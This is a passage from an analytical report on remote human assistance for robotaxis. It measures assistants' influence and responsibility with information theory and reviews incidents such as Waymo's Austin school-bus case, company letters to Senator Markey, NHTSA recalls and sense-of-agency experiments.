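A vehicle can also run out of options before anyone contacts the worker. Tandon and colleagues collected public reports of automated vehicles that stopped in bad places. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach, where they blocked traffic and could not clear the road. In 2024, several vehicles in Austin, Texas, pulled over because of severe weather, as their designers intended, but some of them partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. These are individual incidents from news reports and public hearings, so they show that the problem occurs but not how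 often.

A more serious case occurred in Austin in 2026, after a shooting that killed three people. A Waymo car stopped in the road near the scene and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle until first responders steered the car away by hand. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) presents the incident as showing the limits of remote supervision when someone must intervene urgently. Two streets earlier, a suggestion to turn left might have prevented the obstruction, but once the car was in the way, a remote assistant could at best have suggested moves among emergency crews and their vehicles.

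Other vehicles can remove options too. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School noted that some robotaxis were blocking others during the San Francisco power cut. Freeing one might have required moving another first. An assistant who handles one car at a time may have a "proceed" button that cannot work until a colleague has moved the car in front.

### Measuring lost influence and lost value

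An observer who can see the taxi but not the worker's screen is unsure what the taxi will do. The worker's influence can be measured by how much of that uncertainty would be removed by learning which button the worker clicked. The click fully determines the taxi's action if all of the uncertainty would be removed, and makes no difference if none would. The amount removed is the mutual information between the click and the action, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

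influence = H(action) − H(action | choice)

Here H(action) is the observer's uncertainty about the action, and H(action | choice) is the average uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the choice. H is the sum of −p log₂ p over all possible actions, where p is the probability of each action. Cramer and colleagues' count of option pairs works well when a button always has the same effect, but mutual information also covers a vehicle that follows an answer only some of the time.

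A worker can have plenty of influence over a choice between bad options, so a second measure is needed for the value lost when the options narrow. This loss is the value of the vehicle's best feasible action minus the expected value of the best option still open to the worker.

cost of narrowing = value of best feasible action − expected value of best available action

The table applies this to the parked van, with invented values for five feasible actions.

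| Action | Value | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Reroute | 10 | The menu has no button for it |
| Pass | 7 | The vehicle check rejects it 30 per cent of the time |
| Pull to the kerb | 5 | The menu has no button for it |
| Wait | 4 | Nothing; it is also the default |
| Call field staff | 2 | The menu has no button for it |

Suppose the worker can choose any of the five options and picks each equally often, and the taxi always complies. The worker's influence is then log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, and narrowing causes no loss. If only "wait" and "pass" remain and the worker chooses each half the time, influence falls to 1 bit.

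When the vehicle check is added, the taxi waits after 30 per cent of "pass" clicks. Half of all clicks are "pass", so the taxi passes in 35 per cent of cases and waits in 65 per cent, which gives 0.93 bits of uncertainty about its action. Knowing that the worker clicked "wait" removes this uncertainty, but knowing that the worker clicked "pass" leaves 0.88 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.44 bits, and the worker's influence is 0.93 − 0.44, or about 0.49 bits. If one "pass" in five also arrived too late for the taxi to use, influence would drop to about 0.36 bits.

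If no answers arrive late, clicking "pass" has an expected value of 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.1. The best available value has therefore fallen by 3.9, from 10 to 6.1. The menu accounts for 3 of this drop because it leaves out rerouting, and the check accounts for the other 0.9. But the 0.9 is a real loss only if the rejected passes would also have been worth 7. If the check mostly stops passes that would have ended in a crash, it adds value, and a designer would be wrong to remove it to give the worker more influence.

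The two measures can change independently. If the taxi always complied, a menu of "reroute" and "pass" and a menu of "wait" and "call field staff" would each give the worker 1 bit, but the first would result in no loss and the second in a loss of 6. Adding buttons for poor options raises the bit count without improving what happens on the street.

Both formulas can mislead if applied carelessly to a company's logs. If the worker mostly clicks "pass" after the van has already gone, clicks and actions will match closely even if the software ignores every click. To measure the worker's influence, engineers need to replay the same scene with different answers or assign the answers at random in a simulator.

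The cost formula has a different problem in that it starts from the present choice set. Suppose the taxi has stopped so close to the van, with another car behind it, that it can no longer reverse. Rerouting is now impossible, so the best feasible action is "pass", worth 7. The calculated cost drops from 3.9 to 0.9, although the worker is no better off than before. A fair assessment would also calculate the cost from the moment before the taxi boxed itself in.

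A choice that carries few bits can still have serious consequences. In Austin, a remote assistant's wrong answer to a yes-or-no question about a school bus let a Waymo car drive past it. If a worker needs to click "stop" in only one case in a thousand, and the taxi always obeys, the worker's influence averages about 0.01 bits per case, but that one click may save a cyclist's life. A low average is therefore a poor reason to remove the stop button.

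### When a shorter menu helps

The cost formula assumes that the worker finds the best option whenever it is available. Real workers may be tired, rushed or unfamiliar with the street, and a long menu gives them more chances to choose the wrong option.

Suppose a worker with all five options finds the best one with probability p, and otherwise picks one of the other four with equal probability. Those four are worth 4.5 on average. The taxi carries out whatever they choose.

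expected value with five options = 10 × p + 4.5 × (1 − p)

A worker with the two-button menu who always clicks "pass" can expect an average of 6.1. The five options do better only if p, the worker's chance of picking the best one, is above about 29 per cent. A worker who guessed at random among the five would pick the best option 20 per cent of the time and average 5.6, which is worse than the short menu, while one who picked it half the time would average 7.25. This comparison favours the short menu because it assumes that the worker never clicks the worse of the two buttons. If they clicked at random, the short menu would average only 5.05, and the five options would do better whenever p was above 10 per cent.

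*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives experimental evidence that narrowing can help. In the study, 1,600 people played a game in which a wildfire spreads across a grid of 100 forest tiles and the player puts out one burning tile at each step. An AI system trained on the game scored every burning tile, and the player could select only tiles whose scores were close enough to the best one. The researchers varied how close a score had to be, from a setting that left practically only the AI's top-scoring tile to one that allowed every burning tile.

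People did best with a fairly strict setting that usually still left them some choice. With it, they scored about 30 per cent better than people who chose freely and 2.3 per cent better than the AI playing alone. The first gain is mostly due to the AI, which was already much better at the game than unaided players. The second suggests that people added something when the system had removed the worst moves and left the final choice to them.

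Straitouri and colleagues call the game a toy task and say that high-stakes uses would have to account for safety. The game's menu always included the move that the AI ranked highest, but a taxi's menu may leave out the best action, as the two-button menu for the parked van does. Designers who leave out an option because it is hard to build, rather than because it is usually bad, cannot expect the same benefit. An average score can also hide the rare case in which the missing option was the only safe one.

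### Douer and Meyer's measure of human responsibility

Like the badly informed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, a person with every option and the last word may change very little. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use information theory to estimate how much of an outcome comes from the human. They mean causal responsibility, a person's actual contribution to what happens, which they distinguish from the duties that come with a role and from legal liability. In the simplest case, a system makes a recommendation and a human chooses what to do:

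responsibility = H(human's choice | system's recommendation) ÷ H(human's choice)

The numerator is the uncertainty about the human's choice that remains once the recommendation is known. Responsibility is zero if the human always follows the recommendation, since no uncertainty remains, and 100 per cent if the human's choice is unrelated to the recommendation. The general version uses the executed action instead of the human's choice and accounts for everything the automation has sensed, worked out and selected.

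Suppose the taxi recommended "pass" and "wait" equally often and the worker had complete authority over the final decision. A worker who overruled one in ten recommendations of each kind would have a responsibility of 47 per cent. With the same authority, a worker who overruled one in a hundred would have a responsibility of 8 per cent.

Douer and Meyer applied the model to an automated weapon whose human operator can overrule every recommendation to fire or hold fire. They assumed that the operator makes the best use of all the information. When the system was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, the operator's responsibility fell below 20 per cent. It rose again if the operator and the system weighted mistakes very differently, since a sensible operator relies less on a system with other priorities. The model ignores time, so responsibility was the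 same whether the operator had to approve each shot or only had the chance to stop it. These two arrangements would differ a great deal in a moving car.

To test the assumption of a perfectly rational human, Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, ran two experiments in which students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle. Defective items tended to be longer, but their lengths overlapped with those of good items. A red or green signal showed how an automated system had classified the item, and the student then accepted or rejected it. Students gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one. They judged 100 items with each of two systems, the first 50 as practice, and learned after every item whether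 they had been right.

The first experiment had 60 students. For half of them, the lengths of the good and defective rectangles overlapped so much that a person using the best cut-off would classify about 69 per cent correctly by eye. For the other half, the figure was 87 per cent. Every student worked with one system of each quality. The second experiment gave 30 students the difficult rectangles and two good systems, one of which was so cautious that it flagged 65 per cent of the good rectangles as defective.

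Douer and Meyer compared the responsibility the model predicted, the responsibility they measured from the students' choices, and the students' ratings of their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Student's eye | System | Predicted | Measured | Own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Poor | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
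| Poor (second experiment) | Good | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Poor (second experiment) | Good but overcautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The model's predictions were close except when students who judged the rectangles poorly worked with a good system whose priorities matched their own. The model predicted that these students would contribute 12 per cent, but they contributed nearly four times as much. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the system's signal. Douer and Meyer attribute this to students overestimating their own ability compared with the system's. A remote worker who insists on overruling good software could make results worse in the same way, and giving that worker more influence would increase the harm.

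Across the six groups, average measured responsibility had a correlation of 0.98 with average predicted responsibility and 0.94 with the students' average ratings. This is a far closer match than Cramer and colleagues found, but six group averages can line up closely even when individuals misjudge themselves badly. The ratings and the percentages also had no common unit, so the match shows that groups with more influence felt they had more, but not that anyone knew how much. Two groups with the same measured responsibility of 85 per cent gave average ratings of 4.9 and 4.2.

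Students seem to have judged their contribution largely by how good they thought the system was. In both experiments, their opinion of the system explained more of the effect on their ratings than their measured contribution did. They also got immediate feedback on every item, which a remote assistant who moves on to the next request may never get. The experiments therefore give some reason to think that people can sense their influence under good conditions, but those conditions were very different from the ones in a control centre. The participants were mostly engineering undergraduates doing a simple task, with 30 seconds to look at each rectangle.

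The measure does not account for the time a decision needs or how much harm an outcome does, both of which matter for vehicles. It assumes that the human and the system behave consistently, so it does not directly apply to a worker who is still learning or getting tired, or to software that changes with updates. It also counts independent choices equally whether they are good or bad, so a worker who ignored the taxi's recommendations and tossed a coin would score 100 per cent.

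The measure is an average, so it also cannot divide responsibility for a particular crash. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, proposed two more measures for a single past event in which the human's choice determined the action. One compares the human's final assessment with those they would have reached from the system's information alone and from their own observations alone. The closer the final assessment is to the one based on the system's information, the smaller the human's share of responsibility.

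The other rates how reasonable the chosen action was, given what the person knew:

reasonableness = e^(value of chosen action) ÷ e^(value of best action)

The best action scores 100 per cent. If the worker at the parked van knew that "pass" was worth 6.1 and "wait" was worth 4, waiting would score about 12 per cent. Halving both values would raise that score to 35 per cent, so an investigator would have to justify the scale before using the score in a dispute. The score also compares the worker's choice only with the actions available on the menu. Clicking "pass" would rate as perfectly reasonable, but the investigator would still have to ask why the menu had no button for rerouting.

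## What remote assistants can and cannot change

The worker with the "wait" and "pass" buttons is imaginary, but several American companies employ people in much the same position. In February 2026 Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions about these workers to seven developers of automated vehicles: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked what an assistant may do to a vehicle, how often assistants step in and how long their messages take to travel. All seven had replied by 26 March.

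The replies are letters from companies to a politician who was investigating them, so they are better evidence of how the companies design and describe the job than of what happens when assistants are busy. Nearly all the companies agree on formal control, saying that the automated driving system drives and the human advises. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compares its assistants to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. Its trucks follow a suggestion only if and when they can find a safe way to do so. Only Tesla says it lets an assistant take over the driving.

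### What an assistant can send

The companies differ more over the menu.

| Company | What the assistant can send | What the vehicle can do with it | Can the assistant move the vehicle directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Information or advice, after the truck requests it | Follow it once it finds a safe way | No |
| May Mobility | Approval of a driving choice, or a suggestion | Accept, adjust, delay or reject it | No |
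| Motional | Approval of the vehicle's plan, or a different path | Carry it out, or hold back if it detects a risk | No |
| Nuro | Limited, structured input | Override it if it could create a risk | No |
| Tesla | Advice, a new path or destination, a short nudge forwards or backwards | Restrict some functions, depending on the situation | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Waymo | Answers to questions, suggested paths | Use or reject them | Only with a 2 mph tool, so far unused outside training |
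| Zoox | An assessment of the scene, or a suggested path | Decide whether and how to act on it | No |

Motional states the formal position most plainly, writing that "at no time is control of the vehicle transferred" away from the automated driving system. It also avoids the senator's term "remote assistance operators". In its main example, a car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up area, stops, and sends the assistant a description of the situation with a proposed plan. The assistant can approve the plan or suggest another path, such as two consecutive lane changes to get around a blocked area instead of waiting for it to clear. The car makes the lane changes itself and does not proceed if it detects an object in the way. The automated system keeps control in Motional's sense throughout, even though the car leaves by the outer lane because an assistant in Las Vegas suggested it.

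May Mobility's assistants suggest or approve driving choices that may take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behavior. Their approval matters because the vehicle presumably would not make the manoeuvre without it. The automated driving system must still validate every suggestion, and can reject, adjust or delay it if road conditions warrant it. The system also does not execute expired commands. May Mobility lists this as a security measure, but it also limits the assistants' influence, because a response that arrives too late has no effect.

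At Waymo, requests to remote assistants range from checking whether a car is empty or clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. In a video Waymo describes, an assistant suggests a route, but the car delays taking it because a cyclist is about to enter the path. Once the road clears, the car reverses to make space, the assistant proposes rejoining the road, and the car does so. The software decided when to follow the route the assistant chose. Waymo picked this case to show its system working well, so it doesn't show how often such exchanges go this smoothly.

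Waymo intends some of its remote assistants' answers to have no effect on what the car does next. When a car detects a collision, an assistant receives an alert and confirms whether one occurred. The car pulls over whether or not the assistant confirms a collision. The answer may still affect what the company's staff do next, such as talking to the police or arranging a tow.

Zoox shows its assistants what the vehicle's sensors pick up, including sound, and the vehicle's planned actions. This is more useful than a question alone, because an assistant who knows the plan can at least judge whether an answer is likely to change it.

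### Moving a stopped car

Tesla's assistants have more commands. They can change the vehicle's path or destination, reboot its systems and move it a short distance at low speed. If everything else has failed, they can drive it, but only if the automated driving system grants access and the car is moving at 2 mph (about 3 km/h) or less. The car then goes no faster than 10 mph (16 km/h). Elsewhere in the same letter, Tesla writes that direct input starts only from a standstill, so the exact threshold is a little unclear.

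Under SAE International's definitions this is remote driving, so a Tesla assistant can switch from advising to driving during an incident. Tesla allows this so that the assistant can promptly move a car out of a bad position without waiting for emergency workers or Tesla's own field staff. Remote driving might have helped after the Austin shooting, when a Waymo car obstructed an emergency medical vehicle.

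Connection delay also matters more when someone drives the vehicle remotely. At 10 mph, a vehicle travels 1.3 metres during a total delay of 0.3 seconds, which is a lot beside a kerb or a pedestrian. Tesla checks the quality of the connection before accepting commands, but it gave Markey no figure for the delay.

Waymo writes that no human can start driving its cars remotely. In the same answer, it describes a tool for a car that has stopped on a high-speed road in the lane next to the shoulder. A specially trained assistant in the United States could prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, for a short distance and at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

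Whether the tool amounts to remote driving is debatable. Under Shi and colleagues' test, the answer depends on where the prompt enters the car's software, which Waymo doesn't specify. The assistant cannot choose the speed and seems to have little freedom over the steering. But a prompt that fixes the speed, distance and steering angle leaves the planning software very little to plan, so "advice" doesn't describe it well.

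Motional has no equivalent. If its assistants cannot resolve a situation, the car stays where it is and the company may send someone to it. Aurora presents the lack of remote control as a security measure, because if its own staff cannot steer a truck remotely, an intruder cannot either. That is a good argument against building such a tool, but the drawback is the time it takes someone to reach a vehicle that is in the way.

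### How often an answer matters

All seven companies refused to disclose how often assistants step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a staff report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies to his questions. Markey had asked for the number of remote sessions per mile or per trip, and for the proportion of sessions in which human input changes the vehicle's driving plan. The second figure would have been the closest thing yet to a public measure of how much assistants actually influence the driving.

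Waymo called the figures trade secrets and argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive. It said the cars send requests even when they could confidently proceed, and resolve the vast majority themselves before an assistant answers. If that is right, the count would greatly overstate how much the humans do. This objection applies only to the first of Markey's numbers, though, and the second would have supported Waymo's case if assistants really do change so little.

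Motional came closest to giving a figure. In 2022 about 90 per cent of its remote interactions were about unusual stationary obstacles. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 6 per cent, which Motional credits to better lane changing and avoidance. The fall shows that the software has taken over one kind of problem, but assistants may be no less busy, because the total number of interactions could have risen.

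Waymo's staffing figures set only a loose upper limit on how often remote assistants help its cars. About 70 assistants on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the cars make more than 400,000 trips a week, so each trip gets at most about 106 seconds of an assistant's attention on average. If a request took 10 seconds to handle, assistants would have time for ten in every trip. The ratio of 70 assistants to some 3,000 vehicles therefore cannot show that help is rare.

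Markey's staff were also worried about delay. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected figures to set beside Waymo's 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad, who are all in the Philippines and make up about half the total:

| Company | One-way delay |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from vehicle to assistant, 80 in the other direction |
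| Nuro | 200 milliseconds |
| Zoox | 333 milliseconds at worst |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not disclosed |

The staff report treats this spread as a serious risk and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It also acknowledges that nobody has identified how long a delay would make remote assistance dangerous. This matters more than the report suggests, because Waymo's assistants take seconds on average to answer anyway. The concern about milliseconds applies best to Tesla, whose assistants can drive, but Tesla is one of the two companies that gave no figure.

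The way companies score assistants may affect their answers more than the network does. Waymo measures correctness and handling time. Motional counts successfully completed interactions and measures the time taken to connect and resolve a request. Scoring speed gives assistants some reason to answer before they are sure. Waymo also gives them a strong reason to be careful, since an assistant who makes a mistake immediately loses their certification and must retrain before returning to live work. Waymo hasn't published how it weighs speed against accuracy, or how it scores an assistant who holds back because the picture is unclear.

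When a review finds that an assistant could have handled a session better, May Mobility builds a simulation of the event for training. The same simulation could also provide the replays needed to measure influence, though May Mobility does not describe using it that way.

### The school bus in Austin

The best-documented case of an assistant's answer going wrong took place in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The main source is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. It gives this sequence:

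1. At about 7:55 in the morning, in daylight and clear weather, a school bus heading west stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out.
2. An empty Waymo car, heading east on the same undivided road, stopped for the bus. It was the first vehicle to do so. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.
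3. The car sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another passenger vehicle passed the bus, heading east.
5. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
6. The car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it did the same.

Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and there was no crash. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals.

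The wording of the prompt, the answer and the order of events are well established, but the reason for the answer is not. The NTSB page does not describe what the assistant could see, how long they looked, or whether the screen offered any answer besides "yes" and "no". If the screen had a "cannot tell" button or a way to request another view, the assistant chose the wrong option. If it had neither, an assistant who had doubts had no way to express them.

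The question also combines two others, so "no" is correct both if the vehicle ahead is not a school bus and if it is a school bus with its signals off. The car would receive the same answer in either case. To answer "no", an assistant who recognised the bus but could not make out its signals would have had to report that they were off. The four vehicles that had already driven past may also have misled the assistant. Both explanations are guesses, and the investigators may find a more mundane cause, such as a misclick.

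Markey's staff suspected that the assistant in this case lacked a US driving licence or was looking at outdated pictures because of a slow connection. The assistant was in Michigan, which rules out Waymo's overseas staff. Delay is also an unlikely explanation. A lag of a fraction of a second would matter only if the bus's signals had changed almost exactly when the assistant answered, and the board describes no such change.

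The other conclusion is better supported. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo's actual promise is that its cars can reject an assistant's suggestions and that it designs them to refuse unsafe paths. The Austin assistant supplied a fact instead of suggesting a path.

A vehicle can check a suggested path against its sensor data and stop if a child is in the way. It is much worse at checking a fact it requested because its own software was uncertain, so the check is likely to be weakest where the car most needs help. A collision check also would not necessarily stop the car from passing a school bus, which may be illegal even when the lane is empty.

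The "No" may not have caused the car to pass. The car was stationary before the answer and moved after it, so the answer is the obvious explanation, but nobody outside Waymo knows what the car would have done after "Yes", or after no answer at all. Waymo's letter says that its cars resolve most requests by themselves, so this one might have set off anyway. Waymo's recent record with school buses makes that a realistic possibility.

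### What federal regulators have asked

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle defects and recalls, began examining how Waymo's cars behave around school buses in October 2025. Two months later, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation, a software fault with no human involvement. Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others would do, the software classed some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus as being in the way, and they drove on. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behavior between 25 September and 14 November. It finished installing a fix on 17 November.

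The Austin car passed the school bus eight weeks after that. A car that stops for a school bus and then wrongly sets off could be following its software's decision or a remote assistant's answer. A pupil on the pavement couldn't tell which, and finding out requires the remote assistance records.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December, asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and what criteria the software or an assistant uses to decide that a car may proceed. It also asked for all video of remote assistance in the incidents and for documents on how Waymo changes the assistants' interface. These were the right questions, and NHTSA asked them almost six weeks before the assistant in Michigan answered "No". Waymo does not appear to have answered them publicly.

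After a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, NHTSA opened a separate investigation, in which it also asked where the remote assistance came from and how much delay it involved. The public copy of Waymo's reply contains the questions but not the answers.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo said it had fixed every affected car. The Austin school district has documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta another six. NHTSA will assess the fix and look for the causes of the later incidents.

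Neither that story nor another edition of it, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), mentions any part played by remote staff. The Straits Times quotes Waymo as saying that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, but less so than it seems, because a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation, and schools were on holiday for part of that time.

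The safety board is investigating the January incident separately from NHTSA. It intends to issue recommendations but has apparently not yet published a probable cause. NHTSA's query could easily end with another software fix, which might leave the prompt and its possible answers unchanged even if some of the later incidents began with an assistant's wrong answer.

Another Waymo recall did give assistants more to do. In April and May 2026, 13 Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Some had failed to recognise the zone, and some had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists mostly software remedies, but also "more Remote Assistance capability" for a car that enters such a zone.

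That addition would help only if something else drew the assistants' attention to the car, because a car that does not recognise a construction zone has no reason to ask anyone about it. The report doesn't describe the new capability. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in November California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways, Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide, and the company announced another recall over closed freeway lanes. The extra remote assistance clearly was not enough, though none of this proves that it failed.

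### Heavy demand in San Francisco

In Austin, a remote assistant's wrong answer affected one car. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, many cars stood still because answers came late. Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services, gives a much fuller account than the company's first public statement.

Traffic lights began to fail at around noon, and for several hours Waymo's cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 pm, requests to confirm that a car could cross a dark junction began to far exceed their usual volume, and the remote assistants fell behind. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm and hurried to park its cars or call them back to the depot. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point.

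Those vehicles had 1,593 "stoppage events", nearly two per vehicle. The commission defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least two minutes in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving off by itself, and staff had to retrieve the car by hand in the others, at most 63. Waymo also knows of two cars that first responders moved.

Waymo warns that the total includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers, not just cars waiting at dark traffic lights. The definition covers only vehicles that cannot proceed without help, but Waymo says that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the assistant's help was necessary. California therefore does not know how many of the stops it counts required human help.

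The filing appears to conflict with Waymo's letter to Markey, written less than three weeks later. According to the letter, the cars continue to make their own decisions while they wait and usually resolve the matter before anyone replies, but according to the filing, cars that send a request about a dark signal "wait until their requests are addressed". Both accounts can be true if some requests are optional second opinions and others hold the car in place. But then a general statement about "most requests" doesn't show how much a particular car depends on its assistant, and the requests that hold a car in place are the ones that pile up in an emergency.

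This case also shows a gap in the measure of influence based on mutual information. If the assistants answered "go" to every request about a dark junction, their choices would carry no information and their measured influence would be zero. Yet the timing of each "go" determined how long a car stood in the junction. Any measure of a remote assistant's influence needs to treat the timing of the answer as part of the choice.

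The assistant has little control over that timing, which depends mostly on how many assistants the company has on duty and how many cars it keeps on the road. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about failed signals. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and can bring in more, move sessions to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available.

### Experiments on the assistant's interface

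Researchers cannot easily tell from a working service's logs which kind of tools is best, because each company gives its assistants only one set. Experiments can compare several. Colley and colleagues did this with simulated roadworks and found that people preferred choosing an offered path to placing waypoints or drawing.

However, the experiment always offered a correct path, which limits how far the result applies. A real vehicle often requests help because its software hasn't found a reliable plan. If every path on the list is bad, a person who can only choose from it must pick a bad one or leave the car where it is, while a person who can draw a path may still find a way through. The experiment shows that selection works well when the software has already found a correct path and a person only has to recognise it. It doesn't show whether people would notice that all the paths were wrong,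 which is a more worrying problem because offering a path implies recommending it.

Motional's arrangement formally covers both situations. The assistant starts with the vehicle's own plan and can suggest a different path if the plan is poor. Assistants may not use that freedom, however, because approving a plan is presumably quicker than working out a new one, and Motional tracks how long they take to resolve a request.

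The roadworks experiment did not test whether the wording of the prompt contributed to the mistake in the Austin case. Its participants decided where a vehicle should go, and they could see the vehicle and the obstacle together. The assistant in Michigan judged a fact, and the prompt did not mention that the car might drive past the bus based on the reply. An experiment could show people the same video and ask some of them "is this a school bus with active signals?" and others "should the car pass this bus?". If the second group made fewer mistakes, that would suggest the wording was partly responsible.

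No published study appears to have measured perceived control among working remote assistants. Companies record whether an answer was correct and how long it took, but neither measure shows whether the assistant thought the answer would change anything. Assistants may not learn this on the job either, because most requests to Waymo's assistants end before the assistant replies, and none of the seven letters describes a routine way of showing assistants what a vehicle did with their answer.

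## How the feeling of control arises and how it is measured

Psychologists call the feeling of control the sense of agency, meaning the experience of causing events through one's own actions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes this experience from the fact of who did what, and from the person's judgement about that fact. Most of the evidence about the feeling comes from laboratory experiments in which students press keys.

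### Where the feeling comes from

One explanation for the feeling of control is the comparator model. When the brain sends a command to move an arm, it also sends a copy to an internal model that predicts how the movement will look and feel. The brain then compares this prediction with what the person actually sees and feels. If the two match, the person feels that the movement was theirs, and a mismatch weakens that feeling.

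The comparator model suits a driver who shares a steering wheel with software, because the driver can feel at once when the wheel does not turn as expected. The worker who clicks "pass" has only a rough expectation, for example that the taxi will soon pull out. The model predicts that the worker will feel in control if the taxi pulls out promptly, and less so if it hesitates or takes an odd path. However, a perfect match leaves no error signal, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that it is unclear how the absence of a signal could produce a positive feeling.

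Wegner and Wheatley, in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), argued that people infer after the event that they caused it, much as they infer that one billiard ball moved another. The inference depends on three conditions:

- Priority: the thought comes shortly before the action.
- Consistency: the thought fits the action.
- Exclusivity: no other cause is apparent.

A worker who thinks "pass", clicks, and sees the taxi pull out has all three, unless the screen shows that the van has just left.

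Wegner and Wheatley tested priority with 51 undergraduates. Each sat opposite an accomplice of the researchers who posed as another participant. Both rested their fingertips on a small board fixed to a computer mouse and moved a cursor around a picture of about 50 small objects. They stopped about every 30 seconds, and the student rated how far he or she had intended each stop. The student also heard words, such as "swan", through headphones. On four trials the accomplice steered the cursor to the named object and stopped it there.

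The students rated these forced stops as 52 per cent intended on average, compared with 56 per cent for stops the accomplice had left to them. Ratings were higher when the word came one or five seconds before the stop than when it came 30 seconds before or one second after. But the accomplice could not always force the stop cleanly, and only eight students had usable ratings at all four timings. The students' fingers were also on the board throughout, so they may have felt they had contributed to a joint movement, which is less surprising than feeling they had made a movement that was entirely someone else's.

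In a later study, *Everyday Magical Powers*, Pronin, Wegner and colleagues had spectators, who touched nothing, watch someone shoot a basketball. Those who had first pictured him succeeding were more likely to think they had influenced his success. A supervisor who watches an automated vehicle and wills it to brake is in much the same position.

Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard (2014), in *From action intentions to action effects*, argue that the feeling of control also depends on what happens before the action, and is stronger when the action is easy to select. They draw on an experiment by Wenke and colleagues, in which people pressed a left or right key in response to an arrow. Just beforehand, the researchers flashed another arrow too briefly for anyone to notice. People reported more control over the result when the hidden arrow matched their key press, although the match did not make the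 result any more predictable.

The effect does not always appear. *Modulation of Reaction Times and Sense of Agency via Subliminal Priming* reports that hidden arrows did not significantly change ratings of control, either in people with functional movement disorders or in the comparison group.

If the ease explanation is right, a worker will feel more in control when the picture is clear and one button is the obvious choice. Yet the worker could easily have less actual influence then, because the software can often handle such cases alone. The worker's answer probably matters most when the scene is hard to read.

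### When the vehicle does what the supervisor wanted

All three explanations predict a strong feeling of control in the earlier example, where the worker clicks "pass" just after the van has left and the taxi would have set off anyway. The result matches the worker's expectation, the thought came first, no other cause is visible and the choice was easy.

They differ once the details change. In every row below, the taxi would have passed whatever the worker clicked.

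| Change | Comparison with expectation | Inference after the event | Ease of choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The taxi sets off 40 seconds late | Weaker feeling | Weaker, if the worker has turned to something else | No change |
| The screen shows that the software had already decided to pass | Little change | Weaker, because another cause is visible | Little change |
| The worker hesitates between the buttons | Little change | Little change | Weaker |

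The best experimental evidence that people can feel more in control as their influence shrinks comes from *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015). In the experiment, 17 students used two keys to steer a moving dot into a square. The dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half the trials, whenever the dot was heading roughly toward the square, the computer ignored any command that would have turned it away.

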